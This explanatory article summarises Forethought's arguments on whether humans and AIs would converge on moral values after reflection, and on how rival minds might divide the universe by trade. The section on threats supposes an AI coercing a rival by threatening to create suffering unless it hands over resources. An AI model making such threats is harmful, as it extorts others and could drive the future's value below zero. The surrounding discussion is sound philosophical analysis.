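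Even a good argument of this kind can go too far. An AI that learned to distrust tribal loyalty might also conclude that nobody should care more about friends and family than about strangers. Dale and Saad say the standing of all these arguments is extremely controversial.

### Whether reflective minds would agree

If all intelligent minds came to agree about what is good once they had thought carefully enough, it would matter less who inherited the universe. Forethought concludes that it is unlikely that most of those with power would reach the correct moral view and act on it.

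People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost anything. That agreement could disappear once technology lets everyone pursue their ultimate aims. Someone who wanted as much pleasure as possible might turn himself into a mind in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which someone who cared about fulfilling desires would consider a terrible waste. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

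Better advice wouldn't necessarily lead people to act on the values they would hold after reflection. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that after years of moral reflection he would give the money to strangers instead, and still buy the present. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. By Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings.

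Forethought reaches the same conclusion whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there aren't, nothing would draw different minds to exactly the same view. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences were best, including many that no one has had.

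This also casts doubt on the common belief that humans would agree with one another after reflection but AIs would not. To agree so precisely, humans would probably need an outside guide, such as moral arguments that any careful thinker would accept, and those might guide AIs too. Without one, humans would probably disagree. Forethought therefore considers it more likely that agreement would extend widely across humans, aliens and AIs, or hardly exist at all, than that it would be limited to humans.

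The argument depends on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. People who would be satisfied with a good life on Earth need much less agreement, since they don't care exactly what happens in distant galaxies.

### Dividing the universe

Minds that disagree can still trade. Forethought imagines one group that wants ordinary good lives and another that wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, an AI lineage that cared about humans might give up its claim to distant stars in return for the Earth.

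Trade helps less when both sides want as much as possible of the same resources. If two groups of equal power split the universe, each gets half of what it could have had. They might do better by combining their aims. If one wants bliss and the other wisdom, they could fill the universe with minds that are blissful and wise. If such minds were 90% as good as the best possible by each group's standards, both groups would get 90% instead of 50%. But even groups whose ideals look very similar may have nothing to combine, like two religions that agree on the importance of worship but worship different gods.

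Threats could destroy these gains. An AI that knew its rival cared about suffering could threaten to create suffering unless the rival gave up some of its resources. If a unit of resources spent on harm does ten times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, and 5% of all resources go to carrying out threats, the value of the future falls from 1 to

0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45.

At 10%, it falls to −0.1, which is worse than an empty universe. Forethought thinks it's worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable expense, but isn't sure everyone would agree to laws against them.

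William MacAskill wrote in an earlier book that he expected the future to achieve less than 1% of its potential value if humanity survived. He now estimates between 5% and 10%, partly because of the possibilities for trade. That estimate is still low, and it depends on agents being able to choose their future. Forethought treats the possibility that nobody chooses, and that evolutionary forces determine the future instead, as a separate danger.

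Trade can protect only what somebody with resources still wants. A lineage of AIs that cared about humans would have to bargain for their protection while there were still people to save, and before competition left the lineage without resources or made it stop caring.
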